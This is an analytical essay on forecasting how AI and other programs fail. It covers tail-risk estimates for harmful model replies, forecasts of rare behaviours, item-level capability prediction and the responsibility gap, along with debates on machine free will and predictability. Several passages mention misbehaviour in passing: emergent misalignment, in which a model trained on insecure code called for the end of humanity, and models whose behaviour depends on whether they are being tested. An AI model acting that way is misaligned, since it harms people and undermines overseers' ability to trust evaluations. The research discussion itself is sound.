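A prediction without a deadline, such as "the program will surprise its designer some day", can never turn out false. It can still be useful. McDermott's warning that R1 would always make mistakes gave Digital a reason to keep checking R1's work. But it didn't help anyone decide how much checking to do, because that depends on how often R1 makes mistakes.

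### How often surprises will come

Suppose the designer tests the program on 3,000 patient records and every dose is what she expected. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − r)^3,000.

This is about 5 per cent when r is 0.1 per cent, and smaller when r is higher. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. After n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

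A failure rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one failure in 10 million uses, the designer would need 30 million trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, but her tests can't show that.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 records cover ten almost identical days for each of 300 patients, she has effectively tested about 300 cases, and the limit rises to 1 per cent. Running a deterministic program twice on the same record gives her no new evidence.

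The rule also does not account for distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases in a test and the cases a system meets in use. The invented face scanner failed because the lighting at the entrance differed from the lighting in the laboratory, and no number of extra trials in the laboratory would have revealed the problem.

Language models add another difficulty, because they usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models on 313 requests for harmful help. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 random replies to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For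 Phi-4, the share rose from 1 per cent to only 27 per cent, so two models with similar results in a single round can differ widely over many replies.

The 74 per cent is not a failure rate, because a request that gets a harmful reply only once in 10,000 times on average still has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one in 10,000 tries. Even at that rate, a service that answers billions of questions will regularly produce harmful replies. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so even a careful measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

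### Forecasting failures that the tests don't contain

A few thousand test questions will probably not include the one question in 100,000 that makes a model fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from how close the test questions came to causing one. For each question, they measured the probability p that the model would give a particular bad reply. This can be above zero even if the model has never given that reply in a test. They then turned p into a score,

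ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century, gives some reason to expect the highest score to rise by about the same amount each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose a designer tests 1,000 questions and finds that the score exceeded by one question in 100 is −1.5, while the score exceeded by one in 1,000 is −1. Extending the line gives the last two rows of this table:

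| How rare the question is | Score | Chance of the bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% |

Even if the designer has never seen the bad reply, she can forecast that one question in 100,000 will produce it more than a third of the time.

The researchers' main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. This margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 per cent would count as a success if the true value were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

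Some of the other forecasts missed by far more, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. These large errors were mostly in forecasts of very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a designer to release a system that she should have held back.

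Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. They drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, and left distribution shift for future work.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user messages labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

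They explain how this can happen with a rare kind of input. Suppose one message in 100 million is likely to make a model fail. A test of a million messages has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of these, while ten billion messages in deployment would contain about 100. If a model's scores on common messages carry little information about its scores on the rare ones, no statistical method can forecast the rare scores from the common messages alone.

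Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that the forecasts come true. They repeatedly make a forecast from a small part of a large set of inputs, check it on the rest, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To discourage the model from matching a forecast by becoming riskier, the training uses only corrections that would lower a risk score. In a game in which the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared error of forecasts on new inputs by a factor of about 60.

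This is an unusual way to improve a second-order prediction, because the designer changes the system to fit the prediction. But it presumably works best when the training inputs already include the rare kinds that matter. A kind of message that nobody has collected could still cause a failure far above the line.

### Which cases will be surprising

A designer can identify the cases in which her predictions are least reliable. But she can't sensibly predict that the program will give a certain patient 5 mg and also predict that she is wrong about that patient. Once she believes the prediction is wrong, she no longer expects the program to give 5 mg. The contrary lamp is an exception only because its designer displayed one prediction while believing another.

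A method that marked exactly the hard cases in advance would be very useful, but one can prove that no such method exists for questions about whether programs halt.

Suppose a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, meets three conditions. A computer can list all its proofs. The theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Whenever a program halts, the theory proves that it halts. The last condition is easy to meet because a complete record of a halting run can serve as a proof. The usual axioms for arithmetic, if true, meet all three conditions.

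Such a theory settles a program if it proves either that the program halts or that it runs forever. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for any program, whether the theory leaves it unsettled. One could then proceed as follows:

1. Use the algorithm to find out whether the program is unsettled.
2. If it is unsettled, conclude that it never halts. If it did halt, the theory would prove this, and the program would be settled.
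3. If it is settled, go through the theory's proofs one by one until one of them shows that the program halts or that it runs forever. Such a proof must turn up, and it must be right because the theory is sound.

This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So no algorithm can tell which programs the theory leaves unsettled.

An algorithm that only printed a list of the unsettled programs, in any order, would also be impossible, because one could run it alongside the search for proofs and every program would eventually turn up in one or the other. There must be infinitely many unsettled programs, because a computer could store a finite list and look programs up in it.

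The proof rules out a method that marks exactly the unsettled programs, but a designer can still mark all of them if she accepts some false positives. For example, she could mark every program that the theory has not settled within its first million proofs. This would also mark many settled programs that only have long proofs. She can also be certain that some particular programs are unsettled. A program that searches the theory's proofs for a proof that 0 = 1 will never halt, because the theory is sound, but by Gödel's theorem the theory can't prove this.

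The designer can still mark the hard cases of a small program, such as patients whose dose depends on the order of the findings, once she has thought of the problem.

### Predicting a model's success item by item

Designers of language models try to pick out the hard cases by learning from earlier results. They usually test a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. An average score isn't much help, because a score of 79.8 per cent gives the same forecast for the easiest question as for the hardest.

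Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, instead rated each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the scales measure how much ability or knowledge a question demands, such as logical reasoning or natural science. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each one, trained a forecaster to estimate that model's chance of success from the ratings and how easy the answer was to guess.

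The scales explain some results that look contradictory. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, got 90.5 per cent on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3 per cent on another. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, so it had an even chance of correctly answering a question at about that level. A typical question on the easier benchmark was at level 2, while those on the harder one were around 4 or 5 on some scales.

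To measure how well a forecaster picks out the failures, one can take a question the model got right and a question it got wrong, and check which of them had the higher forecast of success. The score is the share of such pairs in which the right answer had the higher forecast. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who guesses, or who knows only the model's average, scores 0.5. A preprint of the study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives these averages over the 15 models:

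| What the forecaster used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| A language model trained on the question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Numerical summaries of the words in the question | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than a language model trained on the text, but they outperformed it as the questions became less like those in training. The word summaries did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, so a designer who had checked them only on familiar tasks would have trusted them far too much.

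The ratings also became less useful on new benchmarks, especially for models that reason at length before answering. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.811 on new tasks and 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands and include too few very hard questions to test the strongest models. They expect a more varied collection to help, which seems reasonable, but they had not shown this. All 15 models are now well behind the leading ones, so a forecaster for a current model would need many more hard questions.

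The forecasters were better at estimating how often a model would fail than at identifying which answers would be wrong. The chance of success stated in the ratings differed from the actual success rate by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A designer could have used these forecasts to plan how many answers to check, but would often have chosen the wrong ones.

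The designer might be able to use the model itself to predict where it will fail. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's stated confidence is an inconsistent and overoptimistic guide to whether it is right. In tests of 12 models on 38 tasks, the models' assessments of their own ability and of the effort a task required usually predicted failure at least as well as their stated confidence did. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes predicting success on mathematics and coding questions from a model's internal activity before it begins its answer.

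All of these methods require someone to define failure in advance by deciding which answers are wrong. The forecaster then learns to predict when those answers will occur. A forecaster trained to predict wrong answers in mathematics wouldn't predict that a model was about to attack another company's computers.

### What kind of surprise it will be

The designer can estimate the probability that a dose will be too high because she knows what counts as too high, but she can't do this for a particular kind of failure she has never thought of. To give a failure a 2 per cent chance of happening, she must be able to describe it, or nobody could tell afterwards whether it had happened. Once she has described it, she has thought of it. Few people could have put a probability on emergent misalignment before 2025, because few had any reason to imagine it.

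She can, however, assign a probability to a catch-all category, "something not on my list". The category is well defined, because anyone can check whether a fault is on the list. The complaint about R1's additions to incomplete orders would have belonged there, because McDermott hadn't thought of a correct addition as a fault. If the designer leaves out the catch-all, the probabilities of the causes on her list must add up to 100 per cent, so she is in effect claiming that the list is complete.

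Past faults can help her decide how large the catch-all should be. Suppose the hospitals have reported 200 faults. Five common kinds account for 188 of them, and each of the other 12 is the only one of its kind. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, which he credited to Turing, for estimating the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of faults:

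12/200 = 6 per cent.

The estimate assumes that the next fault will come from the same source as the first 200. If the hospitals start treating children, or a colleague rewrites the rules, the estimate may be far too low. It also doesn't predict what the new kind of fault will be. And because it counts a new kind of spelling mistake on the screen the same as a new kind of overdose, she can't use it to judge how much harm the fault will do.

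The catch-all causes trouble when she tries to learn from evidence. Suppose the program stops printing doses in one hospital. Beforehand, she gave the causes on her list a total probability of 90 per cent and the catch-all 10 per cent. If each listed cause would make a failure like this 1 per cent likely, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the catch-all a new probability of

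0.1L / (0.1L + 0.9 × 0.01),

where L is the probability of such a failure if the cause is something not on her list. She has no good way to find L, because the unknown cause might make the failure certain or rule it out. If L is 0, the new probability is 0, and if L is 1, it is about 92 per cent.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists get around this problem by comparing only the hypotheses that somebody has stated. The designer can do the same. L doesn't affect the ratio between the probabilities of two listed causes, so she can conclude, for example, that a network fault is three times as likely as a bad rule. She still can't say that the cause is probably a network fault, because the real cause may not be on her list.

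A designer can also make the categories so broad that they leave nothing out. For example, any wrong dose is either too high or too low, whatever caused it. Categories this broad are enough for some precautions. A limit on the pump prevents large overdoses, even from causes nobody has imagined, as long as those causes don't affect the pump itself. But the limit doesn't protect a patient whose dose is too low, or help the designer find the cause of an error.

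### Matthias and the responsibility gap

How broadly one describes a kind of failure also matters in an argument about responsibility. Andreas Matthias, a former programmer who turned to robot ethics, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody could have predicted it. The argument in Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, has roughly four steps:

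1. A person is responsible for a machine's action only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that its designer can't foresee.
3. She therefore can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold her responsible for that action, and the person operating the machine has no more control over it than she does.

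In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns an office building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and his company loses a lot of money. The designer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but she couldn't have predicted this wait. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child while running around an apartment. Matthias stresses that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer can't remove them all without stopping it from learning.

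Matthias thinks expert systems are much less of a problem, because people can inspect and correct their rules at any time. But XCON's maintainers could read all 6,200 rules and still struggled to foresee what a change would do. If failing to predict a particular action removes responsibility, it should also excuse the designers of large expert systems. He could reply that they can at least correct a bad rule once they find it. That gives them control over later cases, but not the case that revealed the mistake.

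The argument is weakest in its step from particular actions to responsibility. Courts generally don't require a careless person to have foreseen exactly what would happen. In the 1961 Wagon Mound case, a ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council held that the company in charge of the ship was not liable for the fire because it could not reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage.

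Two years later, the House of Lords decided a Scottish case, Hughes v Lord Advocate. Workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion, and he fell in and was severely burned. The court held that it was enough that anyone could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

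By this standard, the designers in Matthias's examples could have foreseen a good deal. The designer of the robot dog could know, without predicting the gallop, that a heavy toy that moves by itself may run into a child. The designer of the elevator could expect it to leave somebody waiting too long while it was learning, and could have added a rule that it answer every call within five minutes. Matthias also describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so they chose the kind of error in advance even though they couldn't predict which patients it would affect.

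It is hard to decide how broad a kind of accident should be. In Doughty v Turner Manufacturing (1964), a worker let a lid slip into a bath of very hot liquid. A chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt, and it burned another worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable because a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. Yet the injured person suffered burns in both Doughty and Hughes, and an eruption differs from a splash no more than an exploding lamp differs from a hot one. The courts seem to have described the kind of accident more narrowly in Doughty than in Hughes.

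The same choice arises with trained systems. Emergent misalignment falls under "the model may say something harmful", which any designer could have foreseen. Hardly anyone foresaw the more specific result, that training on insecure code would make the model call for the end of humanity. A sensible test is whether foreseeing the broader kind of failure would have given the designer a reason to take a precaution that worked. Here, it might have led her to ask the model questions about subjects other than code.

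Another reply to Matthias is that the designer can foresee her own ignorance. A driver in thick fog can't tell what is on the road ahead, but she knows this and can slow down. Similarly, a designer who knows she can't predict a learning machine can still choose whether to release it, and under what limits. Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of the dangers. He treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's wait, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

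This reply isn't enough by itself either. Every designer of a complicated machine knows that it may do something she has not thought of. If that knowledge were enough to make her responsible for whatever the machine did, a careful designer would be as responsible as a reckless one. It does more to make her responsible when she also knows that a failure could do serious harm, and when she could have taken a precaution, such as trying the dosing program in one hospital before releasing it to a hundred.

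Matthias doesn't think a forecast of how often a machine will fail answers the question. He writes that even if 97 per cent of elevators work within 1 per cent of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors. He is right that the figure doesn't show that the designer foresaw the executive's wait. But she could use it to predict that about three elevators in every hundred would fall short of that standard, and consider this when deciding whether to sell them. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the responsibility gap still had no accepted solution.

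## Whether machine behaviour is unpredictable in a different way from human behaviour

Matthias's argument is about machines, but nobody can predict everything an employee will do either. A hospital manager doesn't know which supplier her purchasing clerk will choose on a given day. If she replaces him with a trained program, she may be no better able to predict its next order, though perhaps for different reasons.

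### The case for a difference in kind

Samuel argued against Wiener that anyone who thinks a machine can act without instructions must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. So he thought that people, unlike machines, can start something that no instruction led to.

People aren't necessarily harder to predict than machines, even if Samuel was right about the will. A clerk may order from the same supplier every Monday for ten years. The contrary lamp has no will, yet every prediction its designer displays turns out wrong.

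In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) uses Gödel's theorem to try to prove that minds are not machines. For any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic, one can construct a formula, G, that in effect means "the system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So it can't prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas regards a machine as a formal system in physical form, since anyone with enough time and paper could write out its operations as steps in a proof. The machine can never prove its own Gödel formula, G, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. An engineer could build a second machine that accepts G, but that machine would have a new formula it could not prove. The same is true of a machine that added such formulas automatically.

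Turing had considered this kind of argument in 1950 and was not very impressed. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person can score this "petty triumph" over only one machine at a time. Lucas answers that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names any machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then finds the formula that it can't produce.

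If this worked, it would limit prediction too. Suppose a designer claimed that her program could list every statement of arithmetic that Lucas would ever accept. He could ask to see the program, construct its G and accept it, and G would be missing from her list. But he has to see the program to construct G, just as the lamp has to receive the prediction, so he can't do this if she keeps the program hidden.

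He must also know that the program's rules are consistent, because otherwise G is false. He probably couldn't check this for a program as complicated as a brain. He can be certain only that if the rules are consistent, G is true, and the program can prove that too. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions many objections. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself.

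Lucas also concedes that, above a certain level of complexity, a machine might stop being predictable even in principle and "begin to have a mind of its own". He would then no longer call it a machine, because by "machine" he means something whose construction and inputs completely fix what it does, so that anyone with enough time could calculate the result. This saves his thesis, but it makes the predictability of machines partly a matter of definition. Complexity alone also wouldn't make a deterministic program unpredictable in principle. XCON's 6,200 rules were much harder to follow than three rules, but someone with the rules, a customer's order and enough time could still have worked out the result.

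Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, makes a proposal that experiments could one day test. It relies on the idea of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody has a reliable way to give even the probabilities of the outcomes. By contrast, a physicist can calculate the probability that a particular radioactive atom will decay within an hour, although nobody can predict when it will decay. Aaronson calls a system "free" if its behaviour is uncertain in the Knightian sense to any outside observer, using any method that the laws of physics allow and that doesn't destroy the system.

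An ordinary program isn't free in this sense. Someone can run a copy to see what it will do or, if it uses random numbers, to measure how often it does each thing. A brain may be different, because predicting it might require details so fine that nobody can record them without disturbing them. Aaronson thinks that known physics and biology are consistent with both possibilities, and that nobody yet knows which is true. He is also sceptical of the larger theory of freedom that he builds on this idea, and says it would be false if brains turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

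This is a better case for a difference in kind than Samuel's or Lucas's, because it is directly about prediction and doesn't depend on the meaning of "will" or "machine".

### Turing on free will and random machines

As a young man, Turing held a view somewhat like the one Aaronson explores. Aaronson quotes Turing as writing that the will can determine what atoms do in a small part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies this.

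By 1951 Turing was much more cautious. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he noted that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet a program determines everything a computer does. He suggested that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. In either case, a machine that imitated a brain would have to appear to have free will.

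He suggests that one way to achieve this is to make the machine's behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. But this isn't necessary, because it is not difficult to design a machine that looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. Suppose a program reads the digits of π in order, and goes left for an odd digit and right for an even one. Its first eight moves are left, left, right, left, left, left, right, right. Anyone who doesn't know the rule can only guess the next move, but someone who does can calculate that it will be left, because the next digit is 5.

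Turing pointed out in 1950 that an observer can't normally tell a machine that throws dice from one whose choices depend on the digits of π. Some people described the dice-throwing machine as having free will, but he wrote that he would not use the phrase himself.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, discusses a 1948 report in which Turing imagines two people who disagree about whether an object is intelligent, because one of them "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Proudfoot argues that Turing thought of free will in the same way, so that whether an agent has it depends partly on how people respond to the agent. This is debatable, since the 1948 passage is about intelligence. But the passage does show Turing knew that the same object can be predictable to one person and unpredictable to another.

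Turing uses the same idea against people who argue that human beings can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He separates rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if pinched. He agrees that nobody could write a complete set of rules of conduct. But people may still obey complete laws of behaviour, and he denies that any amount of searching could justify the conclusion that there are no such laws.

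Turing supported this point by challenging people to predict the replies of his small Manchester program. At two seconds per reply, trying all roughly 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers as inputs would take more than 600 million years. A thousand years of uninterrupted questions would cover fewer than two in a million of them. The program followed laws, but he thought that nobody could find them from its replies.

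A manager who has watched her clerk for years without finding a law behind his choices therefore can't conclude that there is none. The challenge doesn't show that a law exists, either. Her evidence would look much the same whether or not there was one.

### Free will without unpredictability

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002), one of the founders of AI research, defines a kind of free will based on a two-part decision. The agent first works out which actions are possible and what would follow from each, then takes the one whose result it prefers. The choice doesn't have to surprise anyone, and a deterministic program can do both parts. Chess programs therefore have this kind of free will, but McCarthy thinks a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly doesn't, because it only reacts to what it sees.

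McCarthy suggests an experiment to find out whether apes can predict how a falling object will bounce. An ape moves a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf, and six baffles then deflect the prize towards the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2^6 = 64 arrangements. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it can predict the bounces.

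Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on its internal structure, not just its behaviour. A tic-tac-toe program that considers the possible moves has it, but one that looks up the same moves in a table doesn't, even though the two play identically and an opponent could predict both equally well. R1, the early version of XCON, rarely tried out alternatives, so it mostly lacked this kind of free will, yet it surprised its designer much more than any tic-tac-toe program would.

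List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that unpredictability is the wrong test for free will and proposes three conditions instead. The system must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. A court asks roughly the same questions about a defendant when it distinguishes a planned crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes.

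A system can meet all three conditions and still be easy to predict. In an early version of the paper, List imagines that he dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can always predict that he will order something else. The order is still his own choice, and his friends predict it correctly because they know his reasons.

This also weakens Samuel's dilemma. He assumed that if people act as mechanically as machines, the will must be an illusion. But List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, meaning they think free will is possible even in a deterministic world.

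List's own explanation of how this can be true depends on levels of description. Suppose someone describes the purchasing clerk as wanting to save money and having three similar quotes on his desk. Many different brain states fit that description. Some may lead him to choose the first supplier and others the second, so the description leaves both choices possible, even if his exact brain state allows only one. The same is true of a program described by its goals instead of its individual operations.

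List's test became less strict between versions of the paper. In late 2024, a system passed only if nobody could explain it adequately without treating it as making choices. Chess computers and thermostats failed because one can explain them as mechanisms. By March 2025, List required only "good explanatory reasons" to view a system as making choices, a standard that a chess computer could meet more easily.

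On either version, free will can make a system easier to predict. If a program has stable goals and acts on them, a designer who knows the goals can predict some of its actions without following billions of operations. Her predictions would be worse for a program whose goals changed whenever someone reworded a request.

### Doyle's attempt to surprise Laplace's demon

Doyle (2022), in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, takes the opposite view and makes unpredictability part of free will. People usually ask whether someone who acted freely could have done otherwise. Doyle thinks it is a mistake to ask this in retrospect, because at the moment of choice there is no action yet to differ from, only an expectation about what the person will do. He therefore asks whether a person can do something that Laplace's demon does not expect.

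Doyle answers yes, based on undecidability. He takes three conditions for undecidability from a 2019 comparison of formal systems by Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues. A system must be able to process a description of itself, have potential access to an infinite space for its calculations, and be able to implement negation, as in the sentence "everything I say is a lie". Doyle argues that people meet all three because they think about themselves, can think of any whole number, and invented the liar paradox.

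The most obvious problem is that if undecidability were enough for free will, simple programs such as Rule 110 would have it too. Prokopenko and colleagues drew the conditions from mathematical systems, Turing machines and cellular automata, which are processes that run row by row. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton with only eight lines of instructions, yet it can carry out any computation on an endless row.

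Doyle can reply that a free agent must also be the source of its own actions, and that a row of cells has no will to be that source. But then people differ from Rule 110 because they have a will, not because of undecidability. A program with goals and a large enough memory could still count as a free agent.

His argument that the brain is infinite is also weak. He counts 100 billion neurons, each firing or not, which gives 2^100,000,000,000 patterns, and adds that finer variations may make the number infinite. Even if the number is only very large, he thinks the brain is still "functionally infinite". But a computer with 12.5 gigabytes of memory has 100 billion bits and therefore the same number of states, so by his reasoning it would be functionally infinite too.

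Even a truly infinite brain wouldn't surprise the demon in the way Doyle's argument requires. The undecidable questions are those with no time limit, such as whether a person who lived forever would ever say a certain word. The demon could still find out what that person will say at noon tomorrow by calculating each step until then. Doyle sets quantum uncertainty aside and assumes determinism for the sake of argument, so this calculation would give the right answer.

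Doyle reports a good objection to List from John Daniel Wright. Suppose a deterministic machine fires an atom at a slit and shows a red light if the atom goes through and a green light if it doesn't. The scientists watching can't tell which light will come on, so at their level of description both are possible. But once the red light has come on, it seems wrong to say that the green one could have come on instead, because the atom could not have taken another path. List's alternatives may likewise reflect only what a coarse description leaves out. He could answer that the lights don't make choices, so the machine fails his other conditions, but the example still shows that such alternatives can exist simply because an observer lacks information.

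### Reading the code

The proposed differences between people and machines are easier to judge one at a time. Suppose the hospital replaces its purchasing clerk with a trained AI agent that reads suppliers' websites, exchanges emails with their staff and places orders.

A designer can read a program, but nobody can read a brain in the same way. This is a difference in what an observer can find out, not in what causes the behaviour, and it depends on who the observer is. If the hospital rents the agent from a company that keeps its parameters secret, the manager cannot inspect them, just as she cannot inspect the clerk's neurons. She knows the agent only by its behaviour, like someone who knows the Manchester program only by its replies.

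The agent's designer can inspect its billions of parameters, but she learns much less from them than MYCIN's builders learned from their rules. She can still measure and change every parameter exactly, which nobody can do to a clerk. The researchers used this kind of access when they turned features of GPT-4o up and down. The designer of a trained system therefore still has an advantage over someone predicting a clerk, but a much smaller one than the designer of an expert system has.

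The manager can also predict the clerk partly from having a human mind herself and knowing how tiredness, boredom and fear of blame affect people. She can reasonably guess that he won't order ten years' supply of gloves to get a discount. She may be much less able to predict the agent this way, even if it writes exactly like a person.

### Exact copying

Anyone with the agent's files can copy them and check that every bit is the same. If Aaronson's possibility is real, no one can do this with a clerk. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any device that perfectly copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The theorem would matter for prediction only if the clerk's choices depend on such quantum details. If they don't, a cruder copy might be enough.

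Aaronson also asks what counts as leaving the original intact. An engineer might replace each of the clerk's neurons with a microchip that does the same job, and then copy the chips. But it isn't clear how she could tell whether a chip did the same job unless she could already predict the neuron.

Copying is the best candidate for a difference in kind. The limit on copying a brain would come from its physical make-up and would apply to every observer, however clever or well equipped. It would limit what observers can find out, but it wouldn't show that the clerk's choices have no causes.

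An imitation is not enough. Turing discusses a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer couldn't predict its exact answer for the value of π, but could imitate it by choosing at random among these:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

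Turing thought an interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Yet if both chose independently with these probabilities, they would give the same answer only

0.05² + 0.15² + 0.55² + 0.19² + 0.06² ≈ 37 per cent

of the time. A language model trained on all the clerk's emails might likewise write messages that his colleagues couldn't tell from his own, and still be a poor guide to what he will order tomorrow.

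Training doesn't make the agent any harder to copy. But its next order also depends on emails from suppliers, some of which are written by people. If nobody can copy or predict those people, nobody can predict an order that depends on what they write. A copy shows how the agent would respond to a given email, but not which email will arrive.

### Replay from a saved state

A designer can save a program's state and rerun the program from that point. She can also change one thing each time. To find out whether the agent chose a supplier for its price, she can raise the price by 10 per cent and rerun the decision. This would help her test List's third condition, which depends on what the system would have done if its beliefs or goals had been different.

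The manager can't do this with the clerk, because if she asks him to make the same decision twice, he remembers the first time. His brain may be just as deterministic as the program, so the difference is again in what she can find out, but it greatly affects her forecasts. Suppose the designer restores the agent's state 100 times, with fresh random numbers each time, and it chooses the cheapest supplier in 30 of the runs. She can estimate that the probability of this choice in this situation is about 30 per cent, and probably between 20 and 40 per cent. The manager can count what the clerk did on similar days, but she can't measure the probability for this day because he makes the decision only once.

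Aaronson's question is quite practical here. The designer can measure how likely the agent is to take each action in a fixed situation, so her uncertainty about it is not Knightian, though the manager's uncertainty about the clerk might be.

The advantage shrinks when the agent acts on the outside world, because the designer can restore the agent but not the supplier it was writing to. She can replay the supplier's recorded replies, but they fit only while the agent's messages stay close enough to the originals. If each message independently has a 0.95 probability of being close enough, the chance that the recording still fits after 20 messages is 0.95^20 ≈ 36 per cent. She can instead simulate the supplier, but the agent may behave differently in a simulation, just as the behaviour of OpenAI's models depended heavily on the test conditions.

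### Randomness

Nothing determines a truly random choice in advance, whereas a fixed formula determines its result. This difference doesn't separate machines from people. A machine can get its numbers from radium, which decays randomly, or from the digits of π, which are fixed, and nobody knows whether truly random events affect what people decide. If the clerk's brain is deterministic and the agent gets its random numbers from radium, Laplace's demon could predict the clerk but not the agent.

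Randomness doesn't have to prevent replay either. Proudfoot quotes a proposal from about 1951 in which Turing gives each learning machine a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s, which it consults whenever it has to choose. The experimenter can fake some entries to control how the machine develops. If he fakes ten, about one in 2^10 = 1,024 machines with unaltered tapes would get the same ten entries by chance and develop as well as the machine with the faked tape.

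The designer of the purchasing agent can likewise record every random number it draws and feed the numbers back to repeat its choices. If the numbers come from a fixed formula, she can also generate them in advance, but if they come from radium decay, she has to wait until the agent has drawn them. Nobody knows how to make a recording that would repeat a human clerk's choices in this way.

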